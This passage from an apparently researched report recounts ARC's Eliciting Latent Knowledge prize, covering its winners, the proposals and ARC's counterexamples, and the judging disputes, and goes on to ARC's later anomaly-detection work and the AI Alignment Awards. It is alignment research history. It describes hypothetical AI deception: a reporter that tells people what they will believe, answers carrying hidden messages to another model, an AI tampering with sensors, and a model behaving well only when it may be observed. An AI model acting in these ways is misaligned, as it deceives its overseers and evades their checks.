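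To win even $5,000, a proposal had to work in a world with all nine features that ARC listed as making ELK seem especially hard, or show that the nine could not hold at once. In such a world, translating the predictor's knowledge into human terms can take far more computation than simulating a person. The natural suggestion of rewarding the reporter for being simple or fast then fails, because the dishonest reporter is simpler and faster. The reporter may also be able to predict what people will believe before it can determine what is true. Undetectable tampering may begin with steps that look nothing like detectable tampering, so practice on detectable cases doesn't help.

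ARC suspected that better training data alone would not solve the problem. An entrant would probably have to reward or penalize something about how the model works inside. This guidance helped people avoid dead ends, but it also steered them towards approaches ARC already favoured.

If several people submitted similar ideas during the contest, ARC might publish a counterexample that later entries would also have to overcome. ARC had already added counterexamples to its list in response to proposals that predated the contest. It gave retroactive prizes for those proposals to David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000).

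Entrants could email ARC a rough outline and expect a short verdict on whether it might qualify, and ARC promised to try to answer every clarifying question, however "dumb". In the discussion under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one entrant proposed rewarding the AI for using concepts that people could recognize when they examined its internal workings. According to the replies, this failed because it would change how the predictor reasoned, and so might make it worse than a competitor's predictor. Spending more on the reporter would be tolerable, however. For example, if training the reporter cost a tenth as much as training the predictor, the reporter's training cost could acceptably double.

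### A contest for ideas or for people

ARC said that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and added that "we aren't trying to only reward ideas that are new to us". Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, wrote in a post urging readers to enter that the contest existed mostly to find potential researchers for ARC to hire.

According to *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers*, ARC had two research staff, Christiano and Xu, and aimed to hire one or two more in early 2022. It invited applications from people with no research background, or with one in another field, and suggested that anyone excited about devising algorithms and counterexamples like those in the ELK report should apply. Interviews were to start on January 3, just as the contest opened. *ARC is hiring* advertised salaries of $150,000 to $400,000, so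 a $5,000 prize was a comparatively cheap way to see how someone thinks.

Karnofsky reported that ARC worried that good candidates would rule themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. ARC had tried to counter this from the start. When it published the ELK report in December 2021, it invited questions "no matter how basic or confused" in *ARC's first technical report* and said it hoped readers would learn to do this kind of research themselves.

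Given these aims, ARC had good reason to pay a newcomer to the field who independently reached an idea it had considered months earlier, because that person had shown they could do the work. An ELK prize is therefore better evidence that the winner could do ARC's kind of research than that they had an idea new to ARC. The AI Alignment Prize, by contrast, had required new ideas, at least on paper.

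### How many entered and what they won

ARC judged the contest in two batches. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers the 30 proposals, from 25 people, that arrived before January 14. ARC awarded $70,000 and counted eight winners, but the list has only seven different names because Jacob Hilton appears twice.

| Winner | Award | What is known of their background |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Marks | $20,000 | Doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard |
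| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | $10,000 | Had co-written alignment research with members of CHAI |
| Scott Viteri | $10,000 | Had commented online about the problem before the contest |
| "P" | $10,000 | Asked to remain anonymous |
| Jacob Hilton | $10,000, plus a $5,000 award with Holly Mandel | Doctorate in set theory; worked at OpenAI before joining ARC |
| Holly Mandel | $5,000 award with Hilton | ARC gave none |
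| Maria Shakhova | $5,000 | ARC gave none |

By the time the contest closed on February 15, the number of proposals had risen to 197. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and none came close to the $50,000. ARC awarded more than four times as much as the AI Alignment Prize had paid out over four rounds.

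About 85 percent of the proposals came in during the last month, partly because of how the deadline changed. ARC at first reserved the right to close the contest early, and one LessWrong reader wrote that this put them off, since they could only work in pieces over several weeks and the contest might end before they finished. ARC received more submissions than it expected, but it decided to keep the contest open until February 10 and then extended the deadline again. Publicity probably helped too. Karnofsky's appeal went out in the contest's first week, and the list of first winners showed that ARC was paying for ideas that did not solve the problem.

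The extra entries strained the judging. ARC admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it had no time to go back and correct mistakes. It also cautioned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

### Who the winners were

Marks, who won the largest award in the first batch, is the contest's best example of a winner from another discipline. According to Marks's own page, *Samuel Marks*, the Harvard doctorate, finished in May 2023, was on p-adic Hodge theory and prismatic cohomology, areas of pure mathematics with no connection to AI. A few months after the contest, Marks became one of 31 fellows in the summer 2022 cohort of MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers under established mentors. Marks then took a postdoctoral position in interpretability, studying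 the inner workings of language models. Marks now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, whose work, according to MATS's *Sam Marks*, includes research on honesty, a subject close to the contest's.

Irving's argument would predict roughly this career for a talented mathematician who meets a well-posed problem. But no public record shows how much Marks had read about alignment before January 2022, or whether the prize influenced the change of field. A mathematician who enters a contest like this may already be thinking of leaving pure mathematics.

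Hilton also trained in pure mathematics but had already worked in machine learning. MATS's *Jacob Hilton* describes a doctorate in set theory from the University of Leeds and work at OpenAI on scaling laws, interpretability and training models with human feedback. Hilton later joined ARC and served as its executive director, a title Christiano now holds. ARC's *Full-time researchers* lists Hilton as one of five, and no other publicly named prize-winner is on the list. If the contest was mainly a search for researchers, it eventually found at least one, but nobody has said how much the prize had to do with Hilton's appointment, and Hilton's experience would presumably have been enough to get an interview without it.

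Krasheninnikov had already worked on alignment. In 2019, Krasheninnikov, Rohin Shah and other researchers connected with CHAI published a paper on how a robot could infer people's preferences from how they have arranged their surroundings. Viteri had at least taken part in the discussion of ELK. One of the four retroactive winners estimated that an earlier comment by Viteri had doubled their chance of having their idea, and so suggested that ARC transfer a quarter of the prize to Viteri. The winner believed ARC had done so.

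Across the contest, ARC named 32 people under the types of proposal that won prizes, including "P" and Karnofsky, who was not eligible. The list leaves out some of the less common approaches, and Viteri and Mandel are not on it. Several of those listed are familiar names in the field. Demski, of MIRI, had shared an award in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize. Maxwell had won in its first round and had just received one of ARC's retroactive prizes. Victoria Krakovna, whose work on side effects at DeepMind preceded Turner's, entered jointly with Vikrant Varma and Kumar, who had also won a retroactive prize. Carl Shulman had commented on the ELK report before ARC published it. Beth Barnes, who entered with Nate Thomas, went on to lead ARC's work on evaluating AI models, which later became the independent organization METR.

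The list also includes people with weaker ties to the field. Adam Jermyn, who entered with Nicholas Schiefer, was an astrophysicist and later moved to Anthropic. Another winner, evidently one of the four retroactive ones, wrote that they had been on LessWrong for about a month. So the contest rewarded a wider range of people than the AI Alignment Prize had, as might be expected with 32 prizes, but it also drew heavily on people who already knew the problem or the people who had posed it.

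Most of the other entrants are unknown. ARC published no affiliations and no total number of entrants. If people in the second batch sent in as many proposals each as those in the first, the 197 proposals came from around 165 people, but that is a guess. ARC did not name the recipients of honorable mentions, and it left entrants to publish their own proposals if they wished. Without the backgrounds of the people who lost, nobody can tell whether outsiders did better or worse than alignment researchers. One unsuccessful entrant wrote that they had spent a lot of time on approaches that seemed to lead nowhere but had learned a few basics of modern machine learning, though it is unknown how common this experience was.

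### Karnofsky's entry

Karnofsky is the only entrant who left a detailed account of his effort. He described himself as having almost no formal technical education. He had never written machine-learning code or worked through a textbook on the subject, though he had read an introductory guide to neural networks. He thought the ELK report required only a basic understanding of deep learning and a vague idea of Bayes nets, and he sometimes found the technical appendices clearer than the diagrams.

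He first read the full report fairly carefully, though only some of its appendices. Then he thought about counterexamples, often on walks, reread the parts that bore on his ideas, and sent ARC a batch of rough proposals for comment. This took 10 to 15 hours, after which he did not think he was clearly on track to win anything. After another 10 to 15 hours, he had proposals that ARC judged worth $15,000, and only Marks won more in the first batch. He couldn't receive the money because he was on ARC's board.

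For someone without technical training, 20 to 30 hours is very little, and it is much less than the month of work that one LessWrong commenter had thought necessary to win the AI Alignment Prize. Karnofsky partly attributed the short time to the form of the contest. ARC asked for one plausible move in a game, even if it eventually failed, rather than a solution to an overwhelming problem, and it supplied several examples of moves and replies. He expected most people to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules.

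But Karnofsky had advantages over a stranger. He had spent years talking about AI safety, including with Christiano, and had used those conversations to ask about whatever parts of machine learning seemed important. He had also read the ELK report in draft. The draft did not explain why some very simple solutions would not work, on the assumption that readers would see the problem for themselves, and the text was changed after he asked about it. The published report thanks him "especially" for his help. ARC's judges were also assessing the work of one of their own board members, although no money depended on it.

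His entry is good evidence that people can do this kind of work without a technical degree, but weak evidence about outsiders, since few people outside ARC can have understood better what ARC was looking for. He himself told readers that a general technical background was probably very important for anyone hoping to do well enough to be hired, while a background in alignment was not.

He also did not think his ideas were exciting as substantive progress on alignment. He had wanted to understand the report well enough to nitpick it, and he felt he had managed that.

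## The eliciting latent knowledge prize: what was proposed and what was new

ARC wrote in *ELK prize results* that several submissions contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, and that their number and quality surprised it. At a high level, however, most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the proposals converged more than it had expected. ARC did not say which ideas were new.

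ARC grouped about 90 percent of the submissions into families and gave counterexamples to each family. Since the direct translator and the human simulator score equally well on the training data, entrants looked for another difference that training could reward or penalize. ARC then looked for a dishonest reporter that would score at least as well on the new measure.

### Making the reporter useful to another AI

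The proposal rewards the reporter when its answers help a second AI guess the predictor's activations, which are the numbers the predictor's network computes while making a forecast. Honest answers should help more than a human simulator's because they contain information that a person couldn't get from the video. In other versions, the second AI had to predict future observations, tamper with the sensors, or defend them.

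But a reporter can be informative without being honest. It can hide a message in its phrasing, so that "the diamond is safe" and "yes, it's still there" mean different things to the second AI. It can also hide a message in its answers to questions that the owners can't answer themselves, because the training data contain no labels for those questions.

Suppose there are 20 such yes-or-no questions. A reporter that ignores the truth can use its answers to send the second AI 20 bits, enough to specify whether each of 20 activations is high or low. Honest answers usually carry less information. If the true answer to each question is "yes" nine times out of ten, independently of the others, 20 honest answers carry only about 9.4 bits, because the second AI could have guessed most of them. The dishonest reporter is therefore more useful to the second AI and gets the larger reward.

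ARC believed that a reporter would essentially always have channels like these, so it gave only an honorable mention to proposals that failed in this way. Other entrants had tried to close the channels. Some stripped out variations in wording or allowed only a few possible answers. Others required the answers to be consistent with one another. If only about 1,000 of the million possible patterns of answers describe a coherent world, the message shrinks from 20 bits to about 10. The reporter also has to find a coherent world that spells out its message, which could take far more computation than answering truthfully.

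To break these versions, ARC had to assume that the reporter could easily find details that people can't check and that the consistency rules leave open. Its extreme example was what is happening on the dark side of the moon. An entrant could avoid asking about the moon, but wherever tampering is plausible, many relevant details remain open, including whether anyone has tampered at all. ARC conceded that sending messages this way might not be feasible, and it awarded these proposals full prizes because breaking them required this extra pessimistic assumption. One entrant who had won $10,000 for such a proposal wrote that they had not found a very convincing counterexample, but also weren't sure the method was promising in practice.

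### Requiring continuous answers

A robber could steal the diamond behind a screen showing a film of the diamond still in place. If the screen takes a second to go up, the camera records the movement and anyone watching can see that something is wrong. In a series of robberies, the screen could go up in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth robbery it would take about a five-hundredth of a second, which ARC supposes is short enough to fit between two camera frames.

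Several entrants proposed penalizing a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. A direct translator's answers would barely change between the ninth robbery and the tenth, because the two are almost identical. A human simulator's answers would switch abruptly, from the diamond being gone in the first nine cases to its being there in the tenth.

The difficulty is measuring how much the world has changed. The distance the predictor's activations have moved is the obvious measure, but it works only if similar activations represent similar situations. A predictor might instead represent the world in something like sentences, where inserting "not" into "the diamond is in the vault" barely changes the sentence but describes a very different world. An honest reporter's answers would then change abruptly, and a human simulator's answers might easily change more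 smoothly.

An entrant could require the predictor to use a more continuous representation, if one exists. ARC replied that the world itself can be discontinuous in the relevant sense, because a small change in a ball's momentum can cause an abrupt change in its position a few seconds later. ARC had not found any definition of continuity that reliably favoured the honest reporter, and no entrant had supplied one.

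### Limiting what the reporter sees

A human simulator needs information about what the video shows, whereas a direct translator needs the predictor's intermediate results about what is happening in the vault. The ELK report had already suggested a penalty for relying on the final parts of the predictor's calculation, which contain the video. Entrants found other ways to exploit the same difference.

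The simplest proposal was to penalise the reporter for every activation it used, while letting it choose which ones to look at. ARC replied that working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than working out what is true, and in those cases the penalty favours dishonesty. This counterexample has the same structure as one in the ELK report but is not technically identical, so ARC found it ambiguous whether such proposals deserved a prize. ARC did not have to make most of these decisions because the proposals usually contained other elements that took more work to defeat.

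An entrant could also fix in advance which activations the reporter may use for each question. That would suit a predictor that simulated the vault point by point, because facts about the pedestal would always be in the same place. It fails if the predictor lists claims in an internal language as it notices them, because nobody can then predict where a given fact will be. Other entrants suggested training many reporters, each on a random selection of activations, in the hope that some selections would be enough for answering honestly but not for simulating a person. But if simulation needs far fewer activations than honest answers do, nearly every selection that allows honest answers will also allow simulation.

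In a more elaborate version, a separate model compresses the predictor's state into a short summary. The summary must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, but not enough to reconstruct the video. Without the details of the video, a human simulator should have difficulty predicting what a person would have thought.

In ARC's counterexample, the compressor contains the human simulator. It computes which worlds a person would consider likely after watching the video, sorts them by their answers to the set of questions, and encodes only the result. This summary can be shorter than anything an honest reporter could use, because it omits all the information in the predictor that a person wouldn't understand. ARC was less sure of this argument than of most of the others. The most naive version of the compressor would have to list every possible world, and 20 yes-or-no questions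 already allow about a million combinations of answers. ARC acknowledged that compression did seem to make dishonest reporting harder, and that defeating the proposal required assuming the compressor could find an approximation that took little computation.

### Reporters for ever stronger predictors

The hardest version of ELK requires an honest reporter for a predictor that thinks in ways alien to people. Some entrants proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter for each. Training would favour reporters that differ as little as possible from the previous one. For the weakest predictor, honest answers may be the simplest option. After that, switching from honesty to simulating a human's answers always adds at least some fixed amount of complexity, so if the steps are small enough, updating the honest reporter should add less.

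ARC noted that this resembles an optimistic view common among machine-learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because staying honest requires only small updates.

The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second method of prediction. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells turns on and off according to fixed rules, and certain patterns called gliders travel across it. A predictor could calculate every cell or track the gliders, and there may be no method in between. Suppose a predictor that calculates cells also begins to track gliders, at first giving the new method a weight of 1 percent. The predictor has changed only slightly, but an honest reporter now needs a complete translation of gliders into human terms. If that takes 1,000 units of complexity and simulating a person takes 100, training will add the simulator. The result would be a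 mixed reporter, honest about whatever the predictor works out from cells and dishonest about the rest.

Entrants might hope that the predictor would develop its own way to convert gliders into cells, which the reporter could use. ARC thought one could just as easily assume that the predictor would do better if it used the same resources to improve the new method until that method replaced the old one.

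### The other proposals

The remaining ideas ranged from new training penalties to better cameras.

| Proposal | ARC's objection |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | The reporter can use that state like a roll of dice to pick among worlds that fit the video |
| Penalize a reporter whose workings help another model predict people | Training can produce a human simulator so scrambled that no other model can make use of it |
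| Use the reporter to change the predictor's state, rerun the predictor, and ask people whether the new answers make sense | The reporter can treat a small change in one place as a coded instruction to tell a particular story |
| Have the predictor hand some of its work to a model that reasons as people do | It can describe an invented world containing a computer that runs whatever calculation it needs |
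| Train on a series of increasingly careful human judges and extrapolate to the truth | The reporter may imitate a judge slightly more careful than any in the series, who still misses some tampering |
| Train in simulations where the truth is known | Realistic simulations are too hard to build, and honesty in them may not carry over to the real world |
| Hide parts of the input at random | A human simulator can make its best guess about the missing parts |
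| Reward answers that help a person predict the rest of the video | A human simulator already uses the rest of the video, so its answers help more |
| Train many reporters and keep those that agree | Dishonest reporters can agree with one another |
| Give the people who label the data AI assistants | ARC's "human simulator" already stands for a model that imitates people with such help |
| Add sensors or make them harder to tamper with | ARC is interested in cases where the owners can't prevent tampering |

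One reader of the results asked whether anyone had thought of placing a lava lamp and a clock in front of the camera, so that people could spot a looped video. This might well catch a human thief, but it doesn't address the case that worried ARC, in which an AI knows ways to corrupt the camera that no person has imagined.

### Why the entries were so alike

The convergence may mean that outsiders have little to add. ARC's two researchers had spent about nine months on the problem, and after 197 proposals, most of the approaches were still ones they already knew. This fits John Wentworth's view that newcomers tend to start with the same few ideas.

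The entrants had all read the same instructions. Most of the families of proposals include a new reward or penalty for the reporter, as ARC's guidance had encouraged, and several directly extended suggestions in ARC's report. For example, ARC had considered penalizing a reporter that would work with many different predictors, and two entrants proposed extending the penalty to any reporter that someone could easily convert into one that would.

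The entrants also influenced one another. During the contest, people interested in AI safety in Berkeley often discussed ELK, and some held weekend retreats to work on it. Even so, entrants seem to have reached similar ideas separately. One proposed passing the AI's instructions along a chain of reporters, as in a game of whispers, and realized on reading the results that this was hardly different from the family of proposals in which the reporter helps another AI.

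Prior guidance probably explains much of the similarity. Ideas that ARC already had could win, so entrants had little reason to spend weeks on something stranger. The guidance does less to explain why nobody overturned the problem itself. None of the families that ARC described tried to show that its nine pessimistic features could not all hold at once. The large number of attempts is some evidence that ELK has no easy solution that a newcomer would notice. It is weaker evidence about whether someone from another field could have reframed the question with more time and fewer instructions. The most unusual submissions may also be among the 10 percent that ARC did not describe.

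### Disputes over the judging

Whether an idea counts as new depends on whether the judges have understood it, and ARC had already admitted that its judgement calls were fuzzy and its standards slightly inconsistent. The anonymous entrant "P", who had won $10,000 for one proposal, argued at length that ARC had misjudged another, which received only an honorable mention.

Most proposals train a reporter to go from the predictor's activations to an answer. P wanted to train a model to go the other way. Given a question and its correct answer, the model learns what the predictor's activations are likely to be, with a penalty for complexity. To answer a new question, the owners compare the possible answers using Bayes' rule:

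P(A | Q, z) ∝ P(A | Q) · P(z | Q, A)

Here Q is the question, A is a possible answer and z is the predictor's actual activations. The first factor on the right is how plausible the answer was beforehand, and the second is how well it accounts for the activations. If "no" was ten times as plausible as "yes" beforehand, but the activations are a thousand times as likely given "yes" as given "no", then "yes" ends up a hundred times as plausible as "no".

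P thought that this would make honesty the simpler option. An honest model that is told there is a diamond on the pedestal can directly produce the activations that represent a diamond. A dishonest one must first consider all the situations in which a person would say this, including one where a screen is in front of the camera, and then produce activations for those. Because the answers in the training data are always right, this extra work has no benefit and is penalized.

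P first assumed that ARC had rejected the proposal because a reporter could answer at random. Christiano replied that ARC had grouped it with proposals that fail because of hidden messages. P objected that the method does not reward informative answers, so training gives the model no incentive to hide messages in them. After several more exchanges, Christiano realized that he had been looking at P's second submission, while P was defending the fifth. He then agreed that the approach currently seemed more promising than those that fail because of hidden messages.

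He also suggested a new way to break it. The model might fill in the activations piece by piece, assuming at first that nobody has tampered with the camera. If it reaches activations that represent tampering, it may conclude that the person who answered "yes" was fooled. Activations for a stolen diamond would then fit the answer "yes" quite well, and the method would report that the diamond was safe. Christiano expected a counterexample like this to work but said he had not yet described it formally and would think about it more. P answered that such behaviour would give the model no advantage in training, and later withdrew the comment.

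Neither side settled the matter in that discussion. If P's proposal survived every counterexample ARC had listed, it qualified for at least $5,000 but received $1,000. A single entry could also need a lot of attention. ARC had 197 entries, and for this one it took a long public argument to establish which document the two sides were discussing.

ARC and a commenter also argued about how unlikely a counterexample may be. ARC had rejected one family of proposals because training might produce a scrambled human simulator, citing indistinguishability obfuscation, a hypothetical technique for rewriting a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. The commenter found an estimate that one existing method would take about 10²⁷ years to obfuscate a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers. ARC replied that if such obfuscation is possible, the computation required need only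 grow in proportion to the size of the program, so a simulator that was simple enough to start with would still require less computation than an honest reporter. The commenter granted that this was sufficient under the contest's rules but still believed that in practice another network could learn to read the scrambled one. ARC's representative partly agreed, but said that this wasn't enough to make the proposals work.

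One commenter objected to the rules themselves. Training data never fully determine what a model learns, so any solution has to assume something about how models are structured. ARC ruled out such assumptions by requiring a method to work for every conceivable model, and the commenter thought this excluded the most promising directions.

The worst-case standard is a serious reason not to treat the contest as a survey of useful ideas. It made judging manageable, since one good counterexample was enough to reject a proposal, but it gave no credit for being likely to work. A method that would fail only for a predictor nobody will ever build could receive the same verdict as one that would fail everywhere, unless ARC found it promising on other grounds. ARC's results are a guide to which proposals it could break, but they leave open which ones might help with real systems.

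### From honest reporters to explanations

The contest did not discourage ARC. In the discussion of the results, Mark Xu put the chance of solving the whole problem, including its worst cases, at perhaps one in three. Xu thought ARC had mostly ruled out solving it with a simple trick but had not found a fundamental obstacle, and did not expect ARC to relax the problem until it did.

By November 2022, ARC was concentrating on a different kind of method. It wanted to find out why the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond and check whether that reason still holds for a new plan, rather than train a reporter to answer questions. In an example from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the diamond normally looks the same from one frame to the next because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect-looking fake between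 two frames, the picture stays the same, but the explanation no longer applies. The owners could reject the plan without knowing what had gone wrong. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, described the general aim as detecting bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

In practice a prediction will have many causes, and the owners won't know which are bad. ARC's proposed test starts with a number ε larger than the share of training cases that could involve tampering. Any set of causes that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases might be the complete set of good ones. If even one of these sets fails to explain a new case, the owners treat that case as suspect.

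Suppose the diamond appears safe in training because nobody tried to steal it (90 percent of cases), because the AI stopped a thief (9.9 percent) or because of tampering (0.1 percent), and let ε be 1 percent. The first two causes together account for 99.9 percent of cases, more than the required 99 percent, so they might be the only good ones, and a new case of tampering is suspect. The owners can't also exclude stopped thefts, because only 90.1 percent would remain. But if the AI had stopped a thief in only 0.5 percent of the training cases, the test would flag a successful defence as well. The method can therefore be too sensitive and reject the clever new plans that people wanted from the AI. ARC hoped to reduce the problem by using several sensors. A camera and a pressure plate under the diamond both give their usual readings if the diamond is there, whether a thief never came or the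 AI stopped one, but a thief who has taken it must fool both sensors.

All this requires a definition of an explanation. Nobody can expect to prove how a large network behaves, so ARC looked for a theory of heuristic arguments, which mathematicians use to estimate an answer when they have no proof. A typical heuristic argument treats two quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a connection. ARC published its first attempt at a theory in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and called this work central to its approach to ELK at the time.

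No contest entry visibly contributed to the new approach. In its account of the approach, ARC says it had already named a version of the idea as its top candidate in the ELK report, published before the contest, and had since come to focus on it almost exclusively. ARC credits outside researchers for related work on explanations and on backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), but it does not mention any of the prize-winning proposals. The contest may still have helped by showing that many alternatives failed, although ARC does not say so.

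ARC also thought other researchers would do better to study anomaly detection than to attack ELK directly. An experimenter can test an anomaly detection method by putting a backdoor in a current model and seeing whether the method catches it. Current models don't pose hard cases of ELK, so an ELK method that worked on them would reveal little about the problem the entrants had tried to solve.

### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

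ELK remains unsolved, and ARC no longer works on it directly. One ARC researcher wrote that ARC made faster conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 than at any time since 2022. That progress was on the more basic problem of predicting a network's behaviour from its weights (the numbers fixed by training) without relying on samples of what it does.

In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer explains the difference with an example from number theory. Suppose someone wants to know whether numbers below 2³⁰, roughly a billion, more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. They check 1,000 numbers at random and find 530 even cases and 470 odd ones. If they estimate by sampling, they assume that the other numbers are similar and get a 6 percent surplus of even cases. For the kind of estimate ARC wants, they would start by presuming that the two cases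 are equally common and that checking one number gives no information about another. The surplus of 60 then applies only to the numbers checked, so the estimated surplus is 60 in a billion.

This caution would be excessive for most purposes, but an AI that behaves well whenever it might be observed would pass any number of sampled tests. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it never has, and then to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low.

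Anomaly detection has become an optional part of the plan. Winer, speaking only for himself, says it has mostly been set aside for now. Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and Winer "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work, though some colleagues remain optimistic.

The contest's obfuscation argument has held up better. If someone can scramble a finished network so thoroughly that its weights reveal nothing, no method that starts from the finished network can work in the worst case. ARC's answer is to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears. This resembles the entrants' idea of training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, since both follow a system through small changes. But Winer cites obfuscation as the reason for ARC's approach, and there is no evidence that ARC took the approach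 from an entry.

Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, gives it about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. *Returning to ARC* describes two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, which he thinks less likely than not. The 10 percent estimate can't be compared directly with Xu's one in three, because the goals are different and Christiano's estimate includes a deadline. He considers the work worth doing as a backup, since he sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people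 control superintelligence.

Other researchers still treat ELK as an example of a problem that is hard to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose failures with public benchmarks for their AI agents to work on, and contrasted these with hard-to-supervise tasks such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge.

ARC has also found other ways to involve outsiders. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a visit made at the invitation of Winer, a former physics postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The visitor had been curious about ARC since its founding, so was not a complete stranger to the field. Winer thinks ARC can now give separate problems to academics in different subjects, each about the kind of mathematical object they already understand. One might work on the networks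 behind language models, another on abstract computing machines, and another on something from condensed matter physics. This is close to what Geoffrey Irving recommends, and very different from the prize, which asked everyone the same question about a diamond.

In 2026 ARC opened another public contest, this one with a numerical score. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asks for a program that takes the weights of a small, randomly generated network and predicts its average output. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, explains on the contest's website that a grader compares each prediction with the average from a very large number of test runs. The grader multiplies the error by a factor that falls as the program uses less of its computing allowance, but never below one half. The lowest score wins $50,000. A separate $20,000 prize goes to the algorithmic idea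 that ARC judges to advance its research the most.

A contestant doesn't need to persuade anyone that a counterexample fails, and ARC encourages contestants to use language models as much as they like. The contest is clear-cut but further from the original problem, because a random network has learned nothing and so has no latent knowledge to elicit. ARC is betting that methods for random networks will extend, one training step at a time, to networks that have some. Jacob Hilton, who won in the first batch of the ELK contest, is one of the organizers.

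The second and final phase closed to submissions on October 17, 2026. When it opened, organizers were still rechecking entries from the $50,000 first phase, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). In a footnote to its announcement, ARC describes all its earlier prizes as either "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda".

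## The AI Alignment Awards: how the contests ran and the goal misgeneralization entries

In late 2022, about nine months after ARC's contest closed, a small team opened two contests under the name AI Alignment Awards. One sought ideas for preventing or detecting goal misgeneralization, and the other sought ideas for keeping powerful AI systems open to being shut down. In *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, the organizers offered up to $100,000 per submission, though they expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000.

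### A contest for newcomers

The organizers said the contests were mainly for people who had never done alignment research. They hoped to find promising researchers, make the two problems better known and make some progress on them. They knew of only a handful of serious attempts at either problem, and they did not expect a newcomer to solve one. An entry could propose a technique, sharpen a definition, describe a new example or point out a new difficulty.

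To reach newcomers, the organizers asked readers to forward the announcement to student mailing lists, chat groups and friends who were good at puzzles, and supplied a message to paste. Most of the publicity therefore depended on people who already followed alignment and their contacts. One reader of the results had never heard of the competition and asked when the next one would be. Full-time alignment researchers could also enter, and when one asked whether they should stay out, the organizers encouraged them to take part.

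Each entry was a 500-word summary with optional supporting documents. The organizers moved the deadline from March 1, 2023, to May 1.

An old draft of the official rules, posted on the contest's website by mistake, shows how the organizers had planned to grade entries. They replaced it, but a reader who noticed that it contradicted the rest of the site had already copied out parts. About ten students would grade every essay without knowing who wrote it, and pass those scoring at least 85 to about five senior researchers. Understanding a core problem counted for a quarter of the score, explaining how the proposal addressed it or otherwise advanced alignment for half, and explaining the proposal's limitations for the last quarter. Novelty was not a separate criterion, although the organizers later described the prizes as rewards for novel contributions. If they kept these weights, an entrant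 could earn half the marks by understanding the problem and explaining the proposal's limitations.

The draft rules named Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, as the source of the money. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $75,000 over 18 months and mentions only the shutdown contest. It updated the amount in January 2024, after the contests had ended, so the figure may reflect what the contests cost rather than what the organizers had available when they advertised $100,000.

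### Objections to the panel and the format

The organizers first named four judges. Richard Ngo worked at OpenAI, Lauro Langosco was a doctoral student at Cambridge, Nate Soares ran MIRI, and John Wentworth was an independent alignment researcher. Langosco and Soares were lead authors on the papers that had defined the two problems.

One commenter thought this panel would look very strange to machine-learning researchers. The commenter quickly checked the four judges' publication records and found one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference, by Langosco. An outsider might conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but couldn't find a senior machine-learning researcher willing to take its ideas seriously. Sam Bowman, a machine-learning researcher, agreed. He expected the judging to be fair, but thought that large prizes, subjective criteria and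 a panel from a small, insular community would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers.

The organizers replied that they had chosen judges who could assess these problems, and that few people had thought about them in depth. They had consulted several machine-learning researchers before the launch, and none had called the contest extremely weird. They were not mainly trying to attract established researchers. Other things being equal, they would have preferred precise criteria and a more diverse panel, but they believed nobody had yet defined the core problems of alignment well enough to make such criteria possible. The first commenter was unconvinced, and guessed that more than 60 percent of the people in their laboratory would react badly to the list of judges.

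Another critic, who had published several papers on building agents that accept shutdown, was glad to see the subject getting more attention but found it odd to seek progress through 500-word essays that students would judge first. The critic suggested that calling this a research contest might offend actual researchers. They also associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that only a scientific revolution could solve alignment, by then a minority opinion among AI safety researchers, and wondered how less radical proposals would fare. The critic volunteered to join the panel.

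The organizers answered the criticism of the format by explaining that the short summary was meant to save entrants time. People could get a reaction to an idea before spending weeks on proofs or experiments, and the organizers would often ask for a longer version of a promising entry. The critic said this explanation made the contest look less weird and advised them to put it on the website. Another reader loved the word limit because it didn't reward effort for its own sake. In the end, all three goal misgeneralization winners attached longer documents to their summaries.

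The organizers did less about the panel. They invited the critic to apply as a judge, but the critic's name is not among those they thanked afterwards. Langosco moved to the first round, where he judged with Thomas Larsen, David Udell and Peter Barnett. That left Soares, Ngo and Wentworth for the final round, including the two judges the critic had been worried about. They still gave one of the shutdown prizes to a team that had used language models to write tests for other language models, which is conventional experimental machine learning.

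The dispute limits what we can learn about outsiders from the list of winners. If people who train models for a living didn't enter because of the panel, we can't tell from their absence what ideas they might have offered.

### The results

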